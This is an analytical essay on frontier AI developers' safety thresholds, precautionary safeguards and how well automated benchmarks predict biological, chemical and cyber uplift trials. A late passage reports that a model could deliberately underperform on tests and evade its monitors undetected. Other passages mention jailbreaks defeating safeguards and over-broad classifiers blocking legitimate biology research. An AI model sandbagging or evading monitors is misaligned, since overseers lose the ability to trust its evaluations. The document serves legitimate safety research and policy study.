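Developers can argue that they know their models best, because they see how a model was trained, how it compares with unreleased versions and how their own staff use it. Singer and colleagues agree that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The Hugging Face breach shows that this knowledge is incomplete, and the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show that outsiders can add to it in a few hours or days. Both are reasons to combine the two sources of evidence. An outsider working without the developer's help would probably do worse than the developer alone or the two working together.

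The shortage of qualified outsiders is a stronger objection. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the reviews it wants. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made a similar argument against the Illinois audits. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

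Outsiders' lack of access is a weaker objection, because developers can grant it. OpenAI gave two government institutes and at least two private evaluators early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. Developers have good reasons to limit who can handle an unreleased model, particularly one with few safeguards, but they could give access to a small number of vetted testers.

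Developers also worry that fixed rules won't work as intended. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic had to abandon both its fixed evaluations and its 6x safety buffer, which supports this concern. New York's 10²⁶ figure could similarly fail to cover a small but dangerous specialised model trained with less computation.

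This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into law, but it doesn't settle who should judge. An outside expert can consider all the evidence, just as an advisory group can. The outsider might be too cautious, because a delay would hurt the company and its customers rather than the outsider. A deadline for outside decisions and a limit on the number of extra tests would reduce that problem.

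### A smaller job for outsiders

Outsiders would need far fewer staff to check developers' judgements than to repeat all their tests. Under one possible arrangement, a developer would have to write a short explanation each time it judged a new model to be far from a threshold. An outside body would read each explanation before the model was released and could order intensive assessments of a few models, choosing some because the argument looked weak and others at random.

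A developer with four models a year and ten risk domains would submit at most 40 explanations a year. Five such developers would submit at most 200, which would take 200 person-days to read at a day each. If the outside body also ordered four intensive assessments per developer, at 50 person-days each, the total would be 1,200 person-days, or about five and a half person-years.

New York's office could not judge which models are near safety thresholds with its current staff. The EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit might be able to, but it has many other duties and would need specialists in each domain.

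## The view that a model which cannot be ruled out should be treated as over the threshold

Finding out how close a model is to a threshold may take longer than the developer has before release. Under the precautionary view, if the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it applies the safeguards without waiting for a clear answer. It spends its remaining effort checking that they work.

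This view reverses the burden of proof, because the developer needs evidence to go without safeguards rather than to adopt them. No test can completely rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, so the rule needs a standard for how much doubt is acceptable. The decision point sets that standard, so a developer has ruled out a crossing when it can defend a probability of crossing below that point.

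Anthropic wrote a rule of this kind into version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, and applied the rule eight days later. In a footnote, Anthropic said there might be "a substantial period" when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction, and so chose to apply the safeguards.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed

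Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy required for models over the lower weapons threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to use these protections for its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown they were necessary. It made this decision before it had the new model's test results, because it wanted to be ready before the protections were required and expected to need practice using them.

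Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that stayed under ASL-2 protections.

| Test | Lines set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning a biological attack | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; over the line above 80% | 83% | 55% |
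| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. Every participant made critical errors.

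Opus 4 was therefore within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was reasonable, since both averages had a margin of 13 points and the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8×. The trial also could not have shown that the model was clearly dangerous. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4×, short of the 5× line.

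The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper line on one virology task but did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside red-teaming groups found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out" the risk, although it did rule out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4.

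The rule leaves much to the company's judgement, as the case of Sonnet 4 shows. The model's scores on both virology tasks were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's criteria called for additional evaluation. Anthropic still decided that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, partly because the specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and its uplift was not much higher than the older model's 1.53×. These reasons are sensible, but a stricter reading of "cannot rule out" would have covered both models.

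### What Anthropic switched on

The classifiers were the most important new protection against misuse. At first they covered only biological weapons, even though the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also began analysing conversations after they had taken place, which allows slower and more accurate monitoring, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak.

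Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. An employee who needs access must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft.

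Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's decisions on biology and cyberattack

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who was not sure the model could do this but thought releasing it without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

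The company reasoned that its previous models had already been nearly at the High threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor, but together they could have pushed the model over it. This is a good reason not to compare each new model only with the one before it.

The intensive assessments did not settle the question. SecureBio gave the agent ten hard questions that depended mainly on searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier o3 model. On tasks that needed less searching, it was about as good as o3. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours using a version that rarely refused requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but they found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

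In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced its approach before it had a model to apply it to. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". Its models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology in June 2025, a month before it classified ChatGPT agent as High.

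OpenAI planned for High capability without classifying every model as High. The first model it classified as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex. It used three automated tests of skills that it had found in every severe incident it studied: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. A model that fails any of them is ruled out, and a model that passes all three gets the safeguards, even though it might still be below the threshold.

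A high score on these screens thus leads straight to safeguards rather than an intensive assessment. This saves time, but it makes where each pass mark is set more important. OpenAI had judged the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High. On the test OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102.

### How precaution changes what is worth testing

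Once a developer has safeguards in place and would keep them after a negative result, another test for the same threshold has almost no value for deciding whether to keep them, as the earlier calculation showed. Developers have therefore cut back on testing. OpenAI listed seven kinds of biological evaluation for ChatGPT agent, including work by outside experts, but only four automated tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in biology like its other recent models.

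Anthropic does much the same with the lower weapons threshold, which it now calls CB-1. It treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached that threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because the model was not at the frontier.

The more important question now is whether a model has reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic ruled this out for Haiku 5.5 by comparing it with stronger models it had already judged to be below CB-2. Such comparisons save work, but a model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular skill. Haiku 5.5 did better than the much stronger Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

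Anthropic has also taken some precautions with a model it judged to be below the higher threshold, CB-2. It gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Opus 5, limiting access to biology research abilities that could be used for harm as well as good.

The saved effort can also go into the safeguards themselves. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help, and that it could fix weaknesses promptly. It also had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. In its red-teaming for ASL-3, Anthropic found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and identified fixes for them.

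Checking safeguards is essential, because a developer that stops trying to establish whether a model is dangerous relies on those safeguards to prevent harm if it is. The UK AI Security Institute quickly jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex, which shows that safeguards can fail. Some capability testing is still useful, since a developer has to know what kinds of help a model can give to decide which kinds to block.

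### The cost to legitimate users

If a model is actually below the threshold, its safeguards burden users unnecessarily. That burden can be heavy. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions diverted to the less capable Opus 5. In August 2026, Anthropic updated the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests, so by its own later standard most of the original diversions were unnecessary. Even after the update, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

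Anthropic's assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help, so it was not a borderline case. If a developer adopted equally broad safeguards for a model only because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold, it would impose the same burden with less justification.

Anthropic replies that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. It also offers verified life scientists access to several of its models with more permissive safeguards. This is a good defence of a temporary measure, but it is less convincing if the restrictions last, because lost medical research is a real harm even though a developer's safety tests don't measure it.

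A developer could limit this burden by setting a date to review each precautionary safeguard and paying for a better capability test if the safeguard is still burdensome then. Anthropic kept the option of withdrawing the ASL-3 protections but set no date for deciding whether to do so.

### Thresholds with no adequate safeguard

Treating a model as over the threshold when it can't be ruled out is fairly easy if the required safeguards exist and the company can afford them. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it had not yet specified the safeguards for ASL-4. It later cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

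A developer that lacks the required safeguards and can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold would have to stop, and could lose its best model because of doubt alone. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the company could not put the required safeguards or equivalent interim measures in place, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.

Supporters of precaution can accept a pause, since a developer that can neither rule out a catastrophic capability nor guard against it has a strong reason to stop. But one company's pause may do little if its competitors continue, which is part of why Anthropic later separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry.

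Treating a model as over a threshold can replace much of the testing only if practical safeguards exist for that threshold. Intensive assessment is most useful where they don't, because the result could decide whether the developer releases the model at all. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra and the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

### What the public doesn't learn

A developer that treats a model as over the threshold whenever it cannot rule this out has less reason to resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. Epoch AI's commentary *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision on Opus 4.

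One reply is that adopting safeguards doesn't prevent anyone from continuing the research. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, for example, though the results were ambiguous. Such studies are valuable to governments and to developers without similar safeguards, whose decisions the results could change. That is a reason for the industry or governments to fund them jointly, on a schedule that doesn't depend on any one release, but it doesn't justify delaying safeguards until the results arrive.

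### The temptation to set the next threshold far away

Once a developer has applied the safeguards for one threshold, the next threshold determines when it must do more. The developer saves money by setting that threshold high enough that no model will reach it soon, or by requiring safeguards that are easy to provide. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to comply with, but said this would have undermined the intent of its policy. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already accused the company of retreating as it activated ASL-3.

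Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a threshold had moved. In May 2025, Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. CB-2 covers replacing the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. A model might reach either one first, and no published test shows which.

A developer can reduce the temptation by defining the next threshold, its tests and its safeguards before it knows how its new model performs, and by having an outside body approve any later change. Version 2.2 met only part of this standard. Anthropic had defined the higher weapons threshold in advance, but for the safeguards it promised only to describe them before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold.

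## Whether automated scores predict what experts and trials find

All four views depend on how well automated scores predict what experts and trials find. If alarming findings often follow high scores and hardly ever follow low ones, a developer can safely reserve its experts for the models that score high. Otherwise it will waste their time on safe models or, worse, release dangerous ones without a thorough test.

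Automated scores can be used to rank models by how much they would help people in a trial, or to judge which side of a threshold a model is on. The second use is harder because it requires knowing what score corresponds to that level of danger, which developers need to know to set an indicative threshold. The published cases give some support for the ranking but little for any particular cut-off score.

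### Anthropic's planning trials

Uplift trials were still rare in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that a quiz was not enough, and that tests should involve real people and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet.

In Anthropic's planning trial, people did best with Opus 4 (2.53 times the score with the internet alone), followed by Sonnet 4 (1.70) and Sonnet 3.7 (1.53). Opus 4 also beat Sonnet 4 on both long virology tasks, so these automated tests ranked the two models in the same order as the trial.

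Other automated tests did not show the difference. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored the same on the weapons questions. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 performed similarly to Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and tests of creative biology, although red-teamers thought it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. A developer that ran only these tests would have had little reason to consult experts.

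The trial is an imprecise standard for judging the automated tests. If its 13-point margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which collects ratios published by developers and researchers, lists 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7 from the results Anthropic released with the model, but 1.5 from the later trial. The model was the same, so the difference presumably came from the participants, the grading or chance. That difference is three times as large as the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and no automated test could closely predict results this noisy.

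### The laboratory trial

Automated scores and trial results disagree most clearly in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. One of the models that participants could use, o3, scored 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to TakeOverBench's dashboard *Biological weapons development*. Expert virologists average about 22%. Yet novices with models completed the core tasks slightly less often than those without (5.2% against 6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

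Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 28% on the virology test with models, above the experts' average, and 5% without. A developer who had run this test on people could still have expected a large effect in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and tasks.

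Specialists who knew about the models' abilities made the same mistake. Hong and colleagues report that the subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The second figure was far too high, but the ratio between the two, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule out that models double the success rate.

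More sensitive measures were closer to what the test scores suggested. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 69% of this group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. A trial that counts only complete successes can miss this kind of help.

Some of the failures also happened on the computer rather than at the bench. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a list before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of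 21% (12 of 56), so a lack of manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than first appeared.

Choosing fragments requires no laboratory skill, so an automated test could have shown that the models were bad at it, especially if the test had used the vague prompts that beginners write. At least part of the gap between the scores and the trial therefore came from the choice of automated tests.

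### Trials published since

Anthropic set a threshold in advance for each of several tests of its Mythos Preview model. In the tests on known biological weapons, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80, and 0.574 on the virology questions, far above the experts' average. Red-teamers gave the model's help a median grade of 2 out of 4, which was equal to the threshold.

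The uplift trial's results differed from those of the automated tests. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, each enough to ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, while Anthropic's threshold was fewer than 1.8. Their protocols were still significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet. The trial's results would have matched the automated tests if Anthropic had measured only whether the model helped at all.

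Mythos Preview did slightly better than Opus 4.6 both on automated scores and in the trial, where the ten people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored about 48% on the virology questions, while people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than those with Opus 4.6. This comparison is rough because the Opus 4.5 group had four days, rather than three, to use their 16 hours.

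For novel weapons, automated testing and human assessments gave conflicting evidence. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts on an automated biological sequence design task. However, none of the red-teamers gave it the top grade for uplift, and no participant in a separate planning trial produced a plan that graders thought was both much improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic relied mainly on the experts' assessments and put the model below its threshold. It made the same judgement about the later Mythos 5, but called that judgement "much less clear" than for previous models.

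In the largest of the newer trials, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with limited technical training to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Participants worked with a pre-release model, with only public tools, or first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

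To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological domain met this standard.

| Domain | Plans with technical instructions from the model (automated check) | Plans that experts graded as having expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
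|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 97.8% | 69% | No |
| Biological | 96% | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 96% | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 97% | 26% | No |

The automated check, which searched conversations for technical and instructional keywords, gave almost the same result in every domain. Even the experts' grades for the instructions did not distinguish the one domain with material uplift, since chemical plans scored as well as radiological ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone cannot predict differences between domains. Their results fit this claim but don't test it directly, because they compared domains rather than models with different benchmark scores.

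The strict standard could also have hidden some uplift. The researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, which makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety research accept more false alarms to avoid misses, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse. The chemical result was not a clear negative, since the model came close to meeting the standard for helping people improve the practical side of an existing plan.

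Some developers now compare a new model with an existing one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a trial in which ten people planned with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, another model. This design is suited to judging whether a release adds to existing risk. It would not reveal that both models were dangerous, and with ten people in each group it could detect only a large difference.

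### Astra and cyberattack

OpenAI's Astra is the best example of agreement. In August, OpenAI warned that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The company ran more tests, concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold, and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

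OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These findings were essential because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, so even a perfect, uncontaminated score on known flaws could not show that a model had crossed it.

The automated tests pointed in the right direction, but the case is weaker evidence for screening than it looks. Expert opinion already contributed to the August warning, so nobody can say what OpenAI would have concluded from the scores alone. The experts had also probably seen the scores before they started. The case also covers only one model, which OpenAI examined closely because it seemed dangerous.

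Agreement was weaker for GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed OpenAI's three automated tests for High cyber capability but had mixed results with outside testers.

### The cases together

The table lists these results alongside two cases in which models scored low. In the first, models were mostly below expert level on public biology tests in early 2023, according to Epoch AI. RAND, a research institute, tested models from that summer with 15 teams and found no significant effect on the teams' attack plans. The second case is Opus 4's ability to automate AI research.

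| Models and domain | Automated result | Intensive result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 models, biology | Mostly below experts | Plans 0.94 times as good as without a model; not significant | Yes, both low |
| Claude Opus 4, AI research | 0.355; below 0.6 rules out the threshold | None of four researchers thought it could replace a junior colleague | Yes, both low |
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Above one of two upper marks on long tasks; no better than Sonnet 4 on questions | Plans 2.53 times as good; experts saw more risk | Partly |
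| Mid-2025 models, laboratory biology | o3 scored twice the experts' average | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) | No clear effect, but a weak test |
| Mythos Preview, known biological weapons | Above the marks on long tasks and virology questions | Red-teaming at the mark; uplift trial short of it | Partly |
| Mythos Preview, novel biological weapons | Nearly matched leading experts at sequence design | Short of the marks | No |
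| Amazon's test model, four domains | Passed the keyword check in all four | Material uplift in one | In one domain of four |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattack | Passed three tests for High | Progress on long tasks; no multi-stage challenges solved | Partly |
| Astra, cyberattack | 100%, and strong results on recent flaws | Working attacks on hardened software | Yes, both high |

Where the results clearly disagree, the automated score suggests more danger than the experts or trials found. Automated tests could also miss dangerous models, but the table includes few low-scoring models among which to find such misses. The two low-scoring cases also rest on small samples, with 15 teams in one and four researchers in the other. Estimating how many dangerous models a test misses requires methods developed in medicine and statistics. The closest case to a miss is Opus 4, which did no better than Sonnet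 3.7 on some biology tests although experts found it more dangerous.

Automated tests seem more useful for cyberattacks than for biology, although there are only two cyber cases. This is probably because the Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do by itself on a computer, and an automated test can measure much of that directly. The lower weapons threshold concerns how much the model helps a person, who must then do physical work.

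### Why the results diverge

A test of a model alone cannot measure uplift, because uplift also depends on how well people do without the model. A model can give excellent answers and add little if the same information is easy to find. Improvements in search engines or public guides would reduce uplift without changing the model's score.

Tests that nearly every model now passes are another problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that might matter more for real-world risk. An overall average would hide those gains, so developers should report results on the hardest questions separately. In its review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests for novel weapons with outside groups and run more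 evaluations with people.

Contamination raises scores without raising ability. Anthropic avoided this in Mythos Preview's sequence-design task by using unpublished data.

Many tests also leave out skills that the real task requires. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows cell handling better than text can. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks, partly because existing tests rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers, while real experiments often produce ambiguous results.

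Users may be unable to apply good answers or to recognise bad ones. In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the group was less convinced in the eighth week than in the second that the models helped. Better training might change this, and so might automation, which removes the novice from some steps. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks that require software, leading models matched or exceeded experts. The researchers then had one model write and run a protocol on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This suggests that the gap between digital and physical results could shrink as laboratories automate, though one success doesn't show how often the approach would work.

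Automated scores can be too low as well as too high. On Anthropic's AI research tests, Opus 4 scored lower (0.355) than the older Sonnet 3.7 (0.440), possibly because Anthropic had written the prompts mainly for the older model. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test it recognises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors.

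Some of the disagreement comes from the trials, because small ones can miss real effects and participants may have less time or skill than a determined attacker. James Zhang points out that automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials are based on different assumptions about the attacker. For example, the Mythos Preview protocol trial used biologists with doctorates, while the laboratory trial used novices. The same model could help one group a great deal and the other very little.

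Trials also become outdated quickly. If a developer compared its 2026 model's scores with the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, the scores and results would come from different models.

### Why past correlations may fail near a threshold

If test scores and trial results had risen together across the last ten models, that would be encouraging, but both could have risen because newer models are better at everything. In that case, the scores might not predict trial results for a model with specialised training.

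The relationship may also curve sharply. A complex procedure works only if every critical step is right, so small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole procedure works. The protocol trial had 18 such steps. If each is right with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance that a protocol has no critical failures is q¹⁸.

| | Average critical failures | Steps right | Chance that all 18 are right |
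|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 63% | 0.03% |
| People with Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's mark | 1.8 | 90% | 15% |
| A hypothetical later model | 0.5 | 97% | 60% |

A trial that counted only complete protocols would probably find no difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because almost nobody would succeed with either. A straight-line extrapolation from those results would predict little success with the next model too, even if 15% or 60% of participants would succeed with it. Errors are not really independent, since some people make far fewer than others, and a perfect protocol can still fail in the laboratory. But as errors became rarer, the success rate would still rise slowly at first and then faster.

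There are also too few models to measure a correlation well. With four models, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to nearly 1. With ten, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.98. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to predict a new model's uplift, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set level. The goal is sensible, but their table of published trials contains only nine ratios, from four tasks. As one standard, they suggest accepting a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one if the uplift on the two tasks has a correlation of 0.25. That would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained, which is far too much for a developer to clear a model based on the result.

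### A study that would settle the question

A good study would test perhaps ten models from several developers, including older and specialised models and some that the automated tests had cleared. Researchers would first record all the automated scores and publish a prediction for each model. They would then randomly assign people to use either one of the models or only the internet, and give everyone the same tasks. The graders would not know which model anyone had used or its automated scores.

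The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how much uplift counts as dangerous. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one possible reference point. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

Tasks that almost nobody completes would make the study impractically large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people per group, or 3,520 for ten models and a control group. If 20% of people succeeded without a model, researchers would need only about 80 per group to detect a doubling, or 880 in total. Amazon's trial recruited 527 people, so a planning study of this size is feasible. A laboratory study could then test three of the models with about 320 people in total, using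 intermediate steps that more novices can complete.

Ten models would still be a small sample for estimating what share of dangerous models a screen misses. If three of the ten exceeded the safety threshold and the screen flagged all three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%, because a screen with that sensitivity would flag all three 5% of the time. Developers would need to repeat the study and combine their results.

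METR proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model between trials. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once researchers have recruited the participants. METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse, for example by tightening safeguards after a worrying result. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse the release, so it would need the evidence beforehand.

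For cyberattack, the equivalent study would be simpler. Experts could spend equal time assessing several models with a wide range of automated scores, without knowing the scores. Unlike the Astra assessment, this would show whether experts also find working attacks with models that automated tests had cleared.

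## Whether distance from a loosely worded threshold can be estimated

Even if a screen predicted experts' findings perfectly, a developer would still need to know which findings count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and other frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift". A developer can't work out from these phrases how far a screening score, such as o3's 44% on the virology test, is from the threshold.

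*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of loosely worded thresholds. One is that reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The paper also cites stricter UK government guidance, under which observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold.

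A developer has to turn a loosely worded threshold into something measurable before estimating a model's distance from it. Even a precise estimate will mislead if the developer has put the threshold in the wrong place.

### How developers score on quantified thresholds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the developer had set quantitative thresholds for all its risks. No developer scored above 25% on this criterion, where 0% means no mention and 100% means exemplary.

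| Score for quantified thresholds | Developers |
|---|---|
| 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |

Developers did better at describing thresholds in words, though the highest score was only 50%, for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The best example of a numerical threshold is OpenAI's for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Outsiders with the right data could agree on whether this had happened. But OpenAI could confirm it only after months of very fast progress, so it would need an earlier warning.

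These scores measure what developers wrote, not whether they chose good thresholds, and a precise threshold could still be far too high. They also cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3. Developers can also remove numbers from their policies. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company left out of the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

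### Criteria for "material uplift"

Amazon's trial of attack planning, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to replace a threshold's wording with numbers. Before collecting data, Gupta and colleagues defined who counts as a non-expert, what counts as an attack, and how much improvement counts as material.

In the chemical domain, non-experts had to have passed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have completed a major or minor in it. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people across the four domains to find 527 participants. Most had to plan an attack that would cause at least 100 casualties, while those in the nuclear domain had to plan how to acquire and smuggle material for a weapon.

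Participants had six hours to write a plan, either with the model or with only ordinary internet search. Some of those without the model later returned for four hours to revise their plans with it. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security graded each plan.

The researchers required a significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale, and they also set criteria for reliability and for the quality of the model's instructions. The model met the quality criteria in all four domains. To judge reliability, the researchers compared the experts' estimates of how likely the plans were to succeed with the record of real plots and thefts.

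| Domain | Real cases that succeeded | Estimated chance of success with the model | Met this criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 214 of 387 (55%) | 11% | No |
| Biological | 23 of 89 (26%) | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 3 of 42 (7%) | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 4 of 23 (17%) | 8% | No |

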